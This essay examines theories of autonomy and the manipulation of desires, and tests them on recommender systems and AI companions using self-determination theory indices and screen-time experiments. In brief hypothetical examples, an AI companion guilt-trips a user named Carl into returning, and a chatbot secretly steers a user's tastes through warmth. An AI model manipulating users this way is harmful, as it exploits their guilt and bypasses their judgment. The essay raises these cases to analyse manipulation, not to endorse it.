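Platforms mostly rely on behaviour. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that the industry has largely abandoned recommender systems based on people's ratings, because ratings are less effective at predicting what users will do. Both versions of Finley will click on the same things, so relying on behaviour makes sense for a company that only wants to predict Finley's next click. But for the same reason, the platform can't tell from the data it already holds which version Finley is.

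In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that recommender systems should learn what users think of their own preferences. They call something a guilty pleasure if a person likes it and dislikes liking it, but they add that the person may not want to be rid of it. For example, a man may be embarrassed by his love of reality television and still be sorry to lose it. Asking people whether they feel guilty about a habit is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether they want the desire behind it to move them to act.

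A sincere yes to that question is good evidence that the person now accepts the motive. It does not show that the acceptance is independent of the influence, because a system that installs a desire may also install the endorsement, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. The answer may also be a rationalization by someone who has found they can't stop.

### Reasons for doing homework

Psychologists have studied a similar question since the 1980s. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, and they cite Frankfurt and Dworkin to explain what they mean by autonomy. Researchers who use the theory ask people in questionnaires why they do something, then sort the reasons by how far people have made them their own.

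Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether the cause of a person's behaviour was internal or external. In *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, Ryan and Connell (1989) started from a weakness in this approach. Guilt is internal, but people who act from guilt can feel pushed, much as the unwilling addict does.

To find out what reasons people actually give, Ryan and Connell interviewed schoolchildren about their work and then turned the answers into a survey. They distinguished four kinds of reasons:

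- External reasons refer to rules, authority or punishment, such as doing homework to stay out of trouble.
- Introjected reasons refer to guilt, shame or approval, such as doing homework to avoid feeling bad about oneself. The child has absorbed the demand but hasn't accepted it.
- Identified reasons refer to the child's own goals and values, such as wanting to understand the subject.
- Intrinsic reasons refer to enjoyment, such as finding homework fun.

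In the first survey, 355 children in grades 3 to 6 rated how true each reason was for them. If the four kinds differ in degree of autonomy, neighbouring kinds should correlate more strongly than distant ones, and they did. Doing homework out of shame correlated at 0.34 with doing it to learn, and doing it to learn correlated at 0.41 with doing it for fun. Doing it for fun correlated at −0.16 with doing it for fear of the teacher's yelling. Ryan and Connell found the same general pattern in three more samples totalling 718 children.

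They also compared the reasons with how hard children said they tried. Introjected, identified and intrinsic reasons all went with greater effort, so effort alone could not distinguish a child driven by guilt from one who cared about the subject. But in every sample, children's reports of worrying and running themselves down after failure were more strongly related to introjected reasons than to any other kind. This suggests that the survey detects differences between people who behave in much the same way.

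However, it does not quite measure what Frankfurt had in mind. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare point out that Frankfurt is concerned with endorsing desires, whereas Deci and Ryan are concerned with endorsing actions. A man who gives to charity mainly to be admired may fully endorse giving and still wish he had a better motive than vanity. He would agree that giving is important to him, so a survey that asked only about giving would miss his dissatisfaction with his motive.

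Ryan and Connell warn that the reasons people endorse may differ from the causes of their behaviour. They think reports of introjected reasons are especially likely to be distorted, because guilt and rigid standards are hard to see in oneself. For example, a companion app user who says "I just enjoy it" may not mention that they also use it out of guilt.

### Two users of an AI companion

Researchers often combine the four kinds of reasons into a single number, the Relative Autonomy Index. *The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* (2022), the official scoring guide, gives the formula

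$$\text{RAI} = 2 \times \text{intrinsic} + \text{identified} - \text{introjected} - 2 \times \text{external},$$

where each term is the person's average rating of the reasons of that kind. A positive score means that autonomous reasons outweigh controlled ones.

The original survey is about schoolwork, but the University of Basel's *User Motivation Inventory* has statements about using a technology, with a blank for the technology's name. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so the index runs from −18 to 18.

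Suppose Nadia and Carl each talk to the same AI companion for an hour every evening, and both find it fairly enjoyable. Nadia uses it to practise Portuguese before moving to Lisbon, and the benefits are important to her. Carl doesn't see much benefit, but he would feel guilty if he quit. Whenever he skips an evening, the companion tells him how much it missed him, and he feels pressure to come back.

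| Kind of reason | Weight | Nadia's average | Carl's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +2 | 5 | 5 |
| Identified | +1 | 6 | 3 |
| Introjected | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| External | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Index** | | **12** | **−1** |

Nadia's score is $10 + 6 - 2 - 2 = 12$ and Carl's is $10 + 3 - 6 - 8 = -1$. Their usage and enjoyment are the same, so the difference comes entirely from their other reasons. The inventory's external statements concern pressure from "others", which presumably meant other people. A researcher studying companions has to decide whether the companion counts as one of them, and Carl's score depends on that decision.

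The index seems to work well for these two, but it can give the wrong result for someone like Bea. She finds the companion great fun (7), sees hardly any value in using it (2), and feels neither guilt nor outside pressure (1 and 1), but she wishes she didn't want to talk to it. Her score is $14 + 2 - 1 - 2 = 13$, which is higher than Nadia's, although on Frankfurt's account Bea is the one who resembles an unwilling addict.

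The cause is the double weight on enjoyment. This weight is reasonable within self-determination theory, because people who do something purely for fun are the clearest case of acting without pressure. But enjoying an activity isn't a higher-order attitude, and even Frankfurt's wantons enjoy things. If a researcher wants evidence of endorsement in the hierarchical sense, the intrinsic ratings mostly add a measure of satisfaction.

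The identified statements are closer to what the theory requires. The Basel inventory also has statements for "integrated" reasons, which concern whether using the technology fits the person's deepest principles and expresses their values. These are close to Watson's idea of what a person stands for and Friedman's idea of attitudes that fit together. Other statements cover "amotivation", the lack of any clear reason to act. Bea would probably agree with one of these, about using a technology while questioning why one continues, but the four-part index leaves it out.

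A single score can also hide conflict. Someone who scores 7 on all four kinds of reason, strongly agreeing with each, gets an index of 0, and so does someone who scores 1 on all four. The first person may be badly torn about the companion, while the second may have no view of it at all. Hierarchical theorists care a good deal about this difference between ambivalence and indifference.

### Whether the reasons form one continuum

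Psychologists disagree about whether the four kinds should be added together. The index assumes that they lie along a single continuum from controlled to autonomous. Chemolli and Gagné (2014), in *Evidence against the continuum structure underlying motivation measures derived from self-determination theory*, tested this assumption on a questionnaire about work and another about education. They used Rasch analysis, which checks whether people's answers fit one underlying scale. They judged the evidence for a continuum weak and argued against using the index, which they also considered statistically problematic.

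Sheldon, Osin and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Dimensionality of Self-Determination Theory's Relative Autonomy Continuum*, came to the opposite conclusion. They built a 24-item questionnaire from existing ones and gave it to samples in the United States and Russia, asking about attending class, studying a major and taking responsibility. Several kinds of statistical analysis supported the continuum. They recommended a single score but found that it worked best without the weights. Without them, Nadia scores 8, Bea 7 and Carl −2. Nadia and Carl stay in the same order, and Bea is now just below Nadia but still looks highly autonomous.

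Gagné and Ryan later co-authored *Evidence of a continuum structure of academic self-determination* (Litalien, Morin and colleagues, 2017), which analysed answers from 547 undergraduates and 571 graduate students with a more flexible statistical model. This model allows each kind of reason to have distinct characteristics as well as a place on a shared scale, so part of the disagreement may be about how strictly "one continuum" has to hold.

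Howard, Gagné and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Empirical Comparison of Motivation Scoring Methods*, compared the main ways of scoring motivation across six samples. Their results generally favoured methods that keep the kinds of reasons separate, and they describe the traditional weights as relatively arbitrary. They also cite a study of competitive swimmers in which introjected reasons predicted who was still swimming after one year but not after two, a pattern that a combined score would have hidden. If something similar happens with AI companions, guilt like Carl's could keep usage figures high for quite a while.

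An endorsement test has reason to use separate scores no matter who is right about the continuum. Even if the four kinds of motivation line up perfectly from least to most autonomous, the top of the scale is enjoyment, and a hierarchical theorist needs to know what people think of the desires they enjoy satisfying. A sensible test would report identified and integrated reasons separately and ask people directly about the desire itself.

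### Actual and ideal screen time

Another approach is to compare how much people use a product with how much they would like to use it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this in a 2020 experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). The final sample was 1,933 American adults with Android phones, recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time, and they answered four surveys at three-week intervals. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

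Survey participants said whether they had used their smartphone too much, too little or the right amount over the past three weeks. Those who answered too much or too little then said by what percentage they would ideally have changed their use. In the first survey, 42 percent said they had used it the right amount and only 0.5 percent said too little. About 57 percent said too much, and on average they would have preferred to cut their use by 34 percent. Facebook was the most tempting app, and the average participant wanted to use it 22 percent less.

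When asked whether smartphone use made their life better or worse, only 19 percent of participants answered worse. At least 38 percent of the sample must therefore have said they used their phone too much but not that it made their life worse. They resemble reluctant Finley, who is glad to have discovered jazz but would still like to watch less. A company that asked only whether its product improved people's lives would not have noticed them.

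Complaining about one's phone is easy, and some people may do it because everyone does, so Allcott and colleagues also looked at what participants did when they could limit their own use. They gave a randomly chosen group a feature for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so participants had to decide in advance how much they wanted to use an app. In most cases they could not override a limit immediately.

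Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 percent set limits that would have reduced their earlier use and kept them through the final weeks of the study. Average use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This is fairly strong evidence that many of them had a settled wish not to act on some of their desires, and would give up money to avoid acting on them.

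A separate randomly chosen group received money for using the six apps less during one three-week period. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted and by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks afterwards. Cutting back when paid is little evidence about endorsement, since people will give up things they value for enough money. But the payments and the limits both narrowed the gap between actual and ideal use, by about 9 and 5 percentage points respectively. The gap would not have narrowed if participants had always wished for a fixed percentage less than their current use.

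Allcott and colleagues estimate from an economic model that self-control problems account for 31 percent of the time people spend on these apps. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including the assumption that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. The sample was also unrepresentative of American adults, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when most participants were using their phones more than before. The surveys helped people set limits that matched their ideal, which probably increased the effect. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on a field experiment, still ranks social media and smartphones among the top activities for which people perceive self-control problems.

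Ideal use measures endorsement less directly than a question about the desire itself. A student with exams coming up may want to watch an hour less television each night because time is short, without objecting to loving television. Researchers could distinguish a shortage of time from an objection to the desire by asking people who want to cut down whether they would still want to if they had more free time.

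Researchers could offer users of AI companions a similar limit and see who sets one. Bea probably would, because she already wishes she wanted the companion less. Carl might refuse because the thought of quitting makes him feel guilty, so it would be a mistake to take his refusal as a sign that he accepts his habit.

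## Whether the origin of a desire matters

Frankfurt's test gives Elsa the same result as Daniel because it depends only on her present attitudes. Many philosophers see results like this as a reason to reject structural accounts. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun, 1999) instead requires people's values to have a causal history free of coercion, manipulation and constraint.

### The manipulation argument

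The general argument against structural accounts has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If someone else installed a person's desires, along with her higher-order attitudes towards them, she is not autonomous when she acts on those desires.
2. Such a person can meet any structural condition, because whoever installs the attitudes can arrange them however the condition requires.
3. So no structural condition is enough for autonomy.

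Structural conditions on autonomy concern only how a person's attitudes relate to one another now, so it is hard to deny that a manipulator could, at least in principle, install attitudes that satisfy any such condition. A structural theorist therefore has to say that people with installed attitudes can be autonomous.

Philosophers mostly discuss this argument in terms of free action and moral responsibility, which are close to autonomy but not the same. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes Ishtiyaque Haji's theory, in which a manipulated person may have all the control that free action needs and still not be responsible, because her values are not authentically hers.

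Robert Kane's example of the argument comes from *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. The residents can do whatever they want, because conditioning since childhood has led them to want only what they can have. They are wholehearted about their lives, and the founder calls the community the freest place on earth. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna, 2012) quotes Kane's reply that the residents' wills are not their own in a deeper sense, because other people created their purposes.

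Kane also wants to draw a conclusion about determinism, the thesis that at any moment only one future is physically possible. If determinism is true, causes beyond our control shape our purposes just as completely as Skinner's planners shape the purposes of the residents, so perhaps none of us is free. Historical theorists can resist this conclusion by finding a difference between manipulation and an ordinary upbringing. But the difference can't simply be that manipulated desires have outside causes, since all desires do.

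### Why Frankfurt rejects history

In 1975 Don Locke challenged Frankfurt with a being, part devil and part neurologist, who controls someone's mind. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, quotes Frankfurt's answer. If the being keeps intervening, the person isn't free. But if the being gives her a stable character and then leaves it more or less alone, Frankfurt sees no reason to deny that she may act freely and be morally responsible.

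He repeated this in 2002, in a reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer. He argued that everyone's character comes from circumstances they did not control, and that it makes no difference whether those circumstances were natural forces or another person's designs. "It is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts," he wrote. But he added that a person's desires have to be reasonably well integrated with the rest of their psychology. Otherwise they are intruders, even if the person has no reservations about them.

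This limit has the odd consequence that more thorough manipulation is more likely to pass Frankfurt's test. A manipulator who implants one bizarre craving in a person probably fails to make it her own, whereas one who replaces her whole character succeeds. Frankfurt can accept this difference, since the craving conflicts with who she is and the new character doesn't.

In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) develops Frankfurt's point about circumstances into an argument. None of us had any control over our psychology when we first began to act. If acting freely required such control, nobody could perform a first free action. So if people ever act freely, they must sometimes do so from a psychology they didn't control, and manipulated people are no different in this respect.

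Cyr uses a short story by Greg Egan as an illustration. Mark, the narrator, has brain damage that leaves him unable to feel pleasure. Doctors give him an artificial neural network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men, and he can adjust his own tastes with an imaginary slider. He uses it to fall in love with a bookshop customer, Julia, and worries that the choice isn't really his. He eventually decides that his situation differs little from anyone else's, since his parents and millions of ancestors were already in his head.

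I think Cyr shows that people don't need to have chosen their own character, but it doesn't follow that every way of acquiring one is equally good. A small child has no considered values that an upbringing could replace, and Mark agreed to his operation. An adult who has spent years working out how to live could lose something neither of them had.

### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known case concerns an adult of this kind. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. In McKenna's version of her history, parties and romance once tempted her, but she decided they got in the way of her work and deliberately weakened her desire for them. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over many years.

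The dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Persuasion fails, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values. They also erase any competing values. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm and concludes that she must have grown bored with her old life without noticing. When she reflects on her values, she finds that they fully support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces that life wholeheartedly.

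Beth now has the same relevant attitudes as Ann, so she meets Frankfurt's conditions as fully as Ann does. But Mele thinks it is hard to see her as free in this part of her life. If he is right, the difference between them must lie in their pasts.

Bratman might explain the difference by pointing out that the brainwashing cut Beth's present plans off from her past ones. Because his theory depends on connections between plans over time, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as historical, although *Disputing Autonomy* classes it as structural. But someone who programmed a child's future plans at birth could produce a continuous life, so continuity alone doesn't rule out all manipulation.

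We may react to Beth as we do because we suspect that her new life is worse. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) discusses another pair of Mele's cases that removes this suspicion. Pat spent years turning himself from a mediocre father into a wonderful one. Paul was happily selfish until scientists implanted much of Pat's value system in him overnight. Both men take out a large loan to send a daughter to college. Paul's change is clearly good for his daughter, but it still seems wrong to give him the credit that Pat deserves.

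McKenna offers structural theorists several ways to explain these reactions. Ann is responsible for more than Beth is, because she is also responsible for becoming a person with these values. Beth has suffered a serious wrong, and sympathy may make us reluctant to hold her responsible for anything. We may also be failing to imagine her vividly enough. If Beth cheated us out of money a month later, after thinking it over as carefully as Ann would, resentment might seem appropriate. McKenna doesn't claim these explanations settle the matter, and he still finds Beth's case strong evidence for a historical view.

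The wrong done to Beth is especially relevant to endorsement tests, which are used to judge the influence rather than the person who results from it. Someone could accept Frankfurt's view that Beth's values are now her own and still condemn the dean for replacing the considered values of a colleague who had already resisted his persuasion. Her later approval of the new values does not justify what he did.

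### Mele's condition

In his historical account, Christman asks whether a person resisted, or would have resisted, the development of a desire. Mele (1993) criticises this idea in *History and Personal Autonomy*. He asks instead whether a change in a person's values bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life, including the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain values. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities by changing her values without giving her anything to assess.

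His account also gives a special role to "unsheddable" values. Mele explains that a value is unsheddable over a period, very roughly, if the person can't get rid of it or significantly weaken it during that time. Such values can be innocent. McKenna, for example, says he could not right now stop valuing his wife's welfare. But if a manipulator implants an unsheddable value, the person can't undo the manipulation before acting on that value.

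Changes that people arrange or agree to are an exception. A smoker might ask a doctor for a drug that removes the craving for cigarettes. The drug changes the desire in a way that bypasses reflection, but the smoker reflected on the decision to take it, so the change doesn't count against the smoker's autonomy.

De Marco quotes Mele's most recent version, from 2019. It holds that a person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible, in doing $A$ if all of the following are true:

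- For years, the person's values ruled out even acquiring a desire to do $A$.
- The person was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
- Very recent bypassing suddenly and radically transformed the values and made $A$ attractive. The person did not consent to it and is not responsible for it.
- Because of the change, the person either cannot intentionally do otherwise, or can do so only thanks to other newly implanted values that are radically unlike the erased ones.

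The inability in the last clause need not be a compulsion. Mele includes the kind Martin Luther supposedly expressed with "Here I stand, I can do no other", where someone sees the situation so clearly that no alternative is a real option. In this sense, Paul cannot refuse his daughter the loan, although his self-control is working normally.

Mele designed this condition to explain cases like Paul's, and it doesn't cover every kind of manipulation. It requires a sudden change, so it would not apply if an AI companion changed someone's values gradually over two years. It also doesn't apply to the residents of Walden Two, who had no earlier values for anyone to replace. People in both cases may still lack autonomy. The condition is sufficient for a lack of freedom but not necessary, so a tester can use it to reject an influence but not to approve one.

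De Marco also asks how people might come to act freely on implanted attitudes. In one case, manipulators give Judith a strong desire to punch her friend Jane but leave the rest of her mind unchanged. Judith can assess this desire by her own standards and will probably reject it. Paul's position is harder because the values he would use to assess his devotion to his children are also implanted, so a morning of reflection doesn't help him much. Mele suggests that Paul could make the implanted values his own if he had always valued happiness above everything else, the scientists had left that value in place, and he learned over the next year that his children's welfare makes him happiest.

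If Mele is right, a manipulated person's endorsement can be evidence of autonomy when it comes from values that the manipulation did not produce. Beth's endorsement of her new life is weak evidence, because the same brainwashing produced both the life and the endorsement.

### Suzie Instant

McKenna tests historical conditions with an imagined being who has no history. A god has just created Suzie Instant as a psychologically normal thirty-year-old. She has false memories of a whole life, including one of her father giving her a pony on her twelfth birthday. She has unsheddable values and good self-control, and is sensitive to a wide range of reasons. She stays at her desk to finish an article when she could have gone to her sister's wedding.

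Suzie Instant does not obviously lack freedom. McKenna compares her with Suzie Normal, who reaches the same mental state after thirty years of ordinary life and makes the same choice. It seems arbitrary to treat them differently because one took thirty years to reach that state and the other took an instant. But if Suzie Instant is free simply because of her present psychology, then so is Beth, since we can suppose that their present psychologies match.

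The reply depends on what kind of historical condition we adopt. A negative condition excludes desires with a bad history, while a positive condition requires a good history. With $O(d)$ again meaning that desire $d$ is the person's own, write $B(d)$ for "$d$ has a disqualifying history" and $G(d)$ for "$d$ has a history of the required kind". The two conditions are then

$$\text{negative: } O(d) \Rightarrow \text{not } B(d), \qquad \text{positive: } O(d) \Rightarrow G(d).$$

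Suzie Instant has no history, so both $B(d)$ and $G(d)$ are false of her desires. She therefore meets the negative condition but fails the positive one. Mele's condition is negative, so he can say that Beth is unfree because of what the brainwashers did, while Suzie may be free because nobody has done anything like that to her. On this reply, Suzie's freedom depends on the absence of a bad history as well as on her present psychology.

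McKenna doubts that a purely negative condition is well motivated. He imagines a version of Ann, Ann\*, whose parents were obsessive professors and who absorbed their values without questioning them. If brainwashers replaced her values, they would not destroy anything she had worked for. McKenna thinks this would still undermine her freedom, because it would take away her opportunity to shape her own values, even if she had never used it. But if freedom depends on that opportunity, people need a history that included it, which is a positive condition. Suzie Instant fails this condition, as Beth does.

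A defender of the negative condition might answer that people can lose things they did not work for. Ann\* inherited her values much as someone might inherit a house, and taking an inherited house is still theft. I find this convincing as an explanation of why the brainwashers wrong her, but I am less sure it explains why her new values would not be her own, which is what Mele needs to show.

Positive conditions have problems too. McKenna points out that many ordinary people may never have had a real opportunity to assess the values they act on, and that those who did often had very little information. A condition that requires such an opportunity could therefore exclude much of what we normally consider responsible action. Such a condition might describe ideal autonomy better than basic autonomy.

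Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people must have taken responsibility for the psychological processes that produce their actions. This involves coming to see themselves, based on appropriate evidence, as having effects on the world and as fair targets of praise and blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that a manipulator could also bring about the required history.

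### Bill and Dr. Z

All of these arguments rely on the intuition that manipulated people are unfree, and Sripada ran an experiment to find out where it comes from. He gave 240 people a story about Bill, who hates a woman called Mrs. White, calmly decides to kill her, and afterwards wholeheartedly endorses having done it. Dr. Z, an indoctrination expert who also hates Mrs. White, had planned to take Bill from an orphanage and raise him to kill her. Half of the participants read that Dr. Z secretly carried out the plan. The other half read that a family adopted Bill first and he came to hate Mrs. White by chance.

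Participants were much less likely to agree that Bill killed Mrs. White of his own free will when Dr. Z had intervened (36 percent) than when Dr. Z had not (91 percent). Murray and Lombrozo likewise found that people judge someone less responsible when that person has been manipulated.

To find out why, Sripada also measured agreement with statements about two kinds of psychological damage. One was corrupted information, such as Bill's false beliefs about Mrs. White or his ignorance of non-violent alternatives. The other was "deep self discordance", a conflict between the killing and what Bill wants deep down. Sripada used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. About 82 percent of manipulation's effect on judgments about free will passed through the two kinds of damage. The remaining direct effect was not statistically significant.

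In a second study, 120 people read the manipulation story with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White and had no irresistible impulse. Sixty-six percent agreed that he acted of his own free will, far more than before but fewer than when Dr. Z had not intervened.

These results support the structural view because both kinds of damage are facts about Bill's present state of mind. If people judge him unfree because they imagine him as misinformed or divided, their intuition about manipulation doesn't support a separate condition about how his desires arose. Sripada concludes that such conditions are unnecessary.

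However, some of his statements also mention history. One says that Bill killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to, and another that Dr. Z constrains Bill to act differently from how he wants to act deep down. Participants could agree with these because of how Bill came to want to kill, not because they imagined a conflict within him now. New data in Björnsson's *Outsourcing the deep self* support this reading. They suggest that most of the effect of manipulation does not come from worries about the deep self. Instead, people seem to doubt that the action reflects Bill's deep self largely because they think factors outside his control ultimately explain it.

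Even if Sripada is right, his results don't support Frankfurt's theory in particular. In the story, Bill wholeheartedly endorses the killing, yet most people who read about Dr. Z's intervention did not agree that Bill acted of his own free will. They seem to have thought free will requires more than endorsement, such as accurate information. The manipulation of Bill also began in infancy, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge Beth, who lost values she had spent years refining.

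### Which influences bypass a person's control

Brainwashing is an easy case. So are some of the methods De Marco discusses for changing criminal offenders without their consent, such as drugs that increase empathy or brain stimulation that reduces aggression. Most influences on people's desires are less direct.

An argument normally works through a person's capacity to assess it. If a friend gives Finley reasons to listen to Coltrane, Finley can judge whether they are good, even if the friend hopes to sell a spare concert ticket. A lie is harder to classify because Finley can assess a false claim about a musician, but only with the wrong facts. This seems closer to Sripada's corrupted information than to bypassing.

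Repetition can change people without giving them any reason to change. Someone may come to like a song after hearing it thirty times in a shop, and this probably bypasses their capacity for assessment. But Daniel's weeks of attentive listening may have worked partly in the same way. He chose to listen because he suspected he was missing something, so the exception for changes that people arrange applies to him but not to the shop's customers.

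Selective exposure limits what a person can assess without impairing their ability to assess it. Finley can judge each clip fairly and still form a one-sided view of jazz, because the recommender never shows clips by people who find jazz tedious. Whether this amounts to bypassing seems to depend on how easily Finley can find other material. Fischer's version of the bypassing view requires "a reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter a new attitude through one's character and practical reasoning. De Marco notes that nobody has fully explained what makes an opportunity reasonable and fair.

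Hidden steering is more worrying because people can't allow for an influence they don't know about. Suppose a chatbot becomes slightly warmer whenever a user mentions jazz. The user may come to enjoy the subject because of this warmth but think the music is responsible. Because the steering is secret, the user is less likely to assess it. But secrecy is different from bypassing someone's control. A friend might secretly plan to convert Finley to jazz but use only good arguments. A court might openly order an offender to take a drug that reduces aggression, and the drug would still bypass the offender's control.

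Bypassing alone can't disqualify a desire, since many everyday influences probably involve some of it. De Marco quotes McKenna's examples of a spike in blood sugar and a moment of inattention caused by bad digestion. Bypassing theorists generally agree that the change must also be significant, but disagree about how to measure significance. It could depend on how many attitudes changed and how central they are to the person, or on how easily the person can resist or revise them. McKenna holds that bypassing undermines freedom only if the resulting attitude is unsheddable and the person had no opportunity to assess it.

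### The historical verdict on Elsa and Finley

On most bypassing views, Elsa is not autonomous in loving jazz, provided that this love is important in her life and she can't shed it. The psychoactive drugs gave her nothing to assess, and the coercive techniques presumably worked by wearing down her judgment. She did not agree to these methods just by joining the cult. If she had known about them and asked for them because she wanted to love jazz, the exception for changes people arrange for themselves would probably cover her.

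Mele's 2019 condition does not clearly apply to Elsa, however. It requires that her earlier values ruled out even acquiring the desire, and she just had no appreciation of jazz. It would apply more naturally if she had been a convinced opponent of such music and the cult had reversed her values overnight. The condition is only sufficient, so even if Elsa fails to meet it, that doesn't clear the cult. A tester who wants to exclude ordinary indoctrination therefore needs a broader rule than the one Mele designed for Paul.

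The cult may have damaged Elsa's capacities as well as bypassing them. Metz (2025) calls one threat to agency in cults "unlearning agency" and argues that it can also arise in abusive relationships and sometimes in religious, military and corporate settings. If Elsa can no longer assess anything the cult tells her, a structural theorist who requires competence could object too, without appealing to her past.

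Finley's love of jazz probably passes. The clips were openly about the music, and the concerts and books that followed gave Finley plenty of opportunity to assess the new taste. The change was also local, like Judith's, so most of the values Finley would use to assess it came from elsewhere. The case would be less clear if the clips had been so one-sided that Finley never encountered a reason to doubt them.

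The desire to keep watching late at night is more doubtful. Suppose the system learned when Finley was too tired to stop and saved its most tempting clips for those moments. It would then have strengthened the desire by bypassing Finley's judgment. On McKenna's view, this influence would undermine Finley's freedom if Finley also had no opportunity to assess the desire and couldn't weaken it before acting on it. If Finley could easily turn off the recommendations after a good night's sleep and chose not to, the desire would be much harder to disqualify.

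On a bypassing view, the platform's commercial motive makes no direct difference, because bypassing concerns how the influence worked. If a friend had shared the same clips and they had affected Finley in the same way, the friend's clips and the platform's would be equally acceptable. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses a rival approach that emphasizes the manipulator's role, which could give us a reason to treat the platform differently from the friend.

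## Christman's test of resistance and alienation

On a bypassing view, Elsa's opinion of the cult's methods has little bearing on whether her love of jazz is autonomous. Christman agrees with Mele that history matters, but he makes the influenced person's response to that history central. One of his examples is a woman who returns from a religious cult reciting its creed, with little left of her former self. As Jennings (1996) explains in *The concept of autonomy*, Christman thinks we are bothered because she seems to have had too little part in acquiring her beliefs, not because they are strange, since people can hold strange beliefs autonomously.

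### The 1991 conditions

Christman published his first version in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). On this version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- the person attended to how the desire was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it;
- the lack of resistance did not occur, or would not have occurred, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
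- the person's reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The resistance condition has an actual and a counterfactual form, and a person only needs to satisfy one of them. Daniel satisfies the actual form, because he noticed his taste changing over several weeks and kept going to concerts. To confirm this, a researcher would need to know what Daniel noticed at the time and whether he tried to stop the change, and a diary might be enough to show both.

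Most desires develop unnoticed, so the counterfactual form of the test matters more. To apply it to Finley, a researcher has to know what Finley would have done on noticing that the recommender kept supplying jazz clips. Finley never noticed, so has no memory of this to report. It is also unclear when to imagine Finley noticing. After two days Finley had no interest in jazz and might have found the clips annoying, but after two weeks Finley might have been glad of them. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman admits that irrelevant accidents can affect what someone would have done in an imagined situation. For example, Finley might have deleted the app on noticing the pattern only because of a bad day at work.

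The condition about self-reflection excludes people who didn't resist because they were unable to. If Elsa watched her taste change while the cult's drugs were working and didn't object, her silence isn't evidence that the change was autonomous.

Christman deliberately makes the rationality condition easy to meet. Minimally rational people do not act on beliefs or desires that conflict in ways they could easily notice. They don't need good evidence for their beliefs, and some of those beliefs may be inconsistent, since hardly anyone has checked all their beliefs for consistency. If someone takes up running because they mistakenly believe it cures asthma, their desire to run can still be autonomous.

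Jennings reports two reasons Christman gives for this low standard. Christman thinks a higher one would reduce being self-governing to being "smart". He also cites Isaiah Berlin's warning that rulers who identify freedom with rationality can oppress people in the name of their "real" selves. Jennings accepts this political danger but doubts it shows that rationality is the wrong standard for judging whether an individual is autonomous.

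Christman also uses the conditions on reflection to answer the regress that troubled Frankfurt. If people reflect with enough self-awareness and minimal rationality, their judgment has authority without a further endorsement. But people's judgments about their own autonomy are then no longer final, because someone else may find that they deceived themselves.

### Mele's addiction specialist

Mele objected in 1993 that Christman's conditions concern only how a desire developed. Weimer (2009) recounts Mele's main example in *Beyond History*. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict to experience the effects directly. Her desire for heroin develops just as she planned, so it meets Christman's conditions. She later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought. She judges it best to get rid of the desire immediately,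 but she can't.

Alice developed her desire autonomously, but Mele argues that she no longer possesses it autonomously. He proposed a further necessary condition. If a person $S$ has a desire $D$ throughout some period, then

$$S \text{ possesses } D \text{ autonomously} \Rightarrow S \text{ can shed } D, \text{ or } S \text{ does not rationally judge it best to shed } D.$$

The second alternative covers people such as a devoted father who could not stop caring about his children but sees no reason to. Alice satisfies neither alternative.

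Weimer thinks this condition is still too weak. He imagines another addict who could quit if she decided to, because she has exceptional willpower and access to a rehabilitation programme. But her addiction keeps her from ever considering it, and she couldn't think about it rationally if she tried. Weimer would also require people to be disposed and able to review a desire when new evidence gives them reason to. Someone might sign up for an AI companion after careful thought and be able to cancel in a minute, yet be so absorbed in the conversations that they never wonder whether to cancel. Their careful decision at the start would not be enough on Weimer's view.

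Mele also questioned Christman's claim that an irresistible desire threatens autonomy only if it is inconsistent with the person's other desires. A sprinter may be unable to resist running when she hears the starting pistol, but that is part of her strategy for winning. Mele imagines that a shout gives her a brief, weak desire not to start. Because spectators have played pranks before, she has a policy of ignoring such shouts unless she sees something in her way. Her desires now conflict, but this doesn't seem to make her any less autonomous in running. She might be less autonomous if she judged it best not to run and could not control her desire to start. This suggests that conflict between desires matters less than whether she can act on her judgment.

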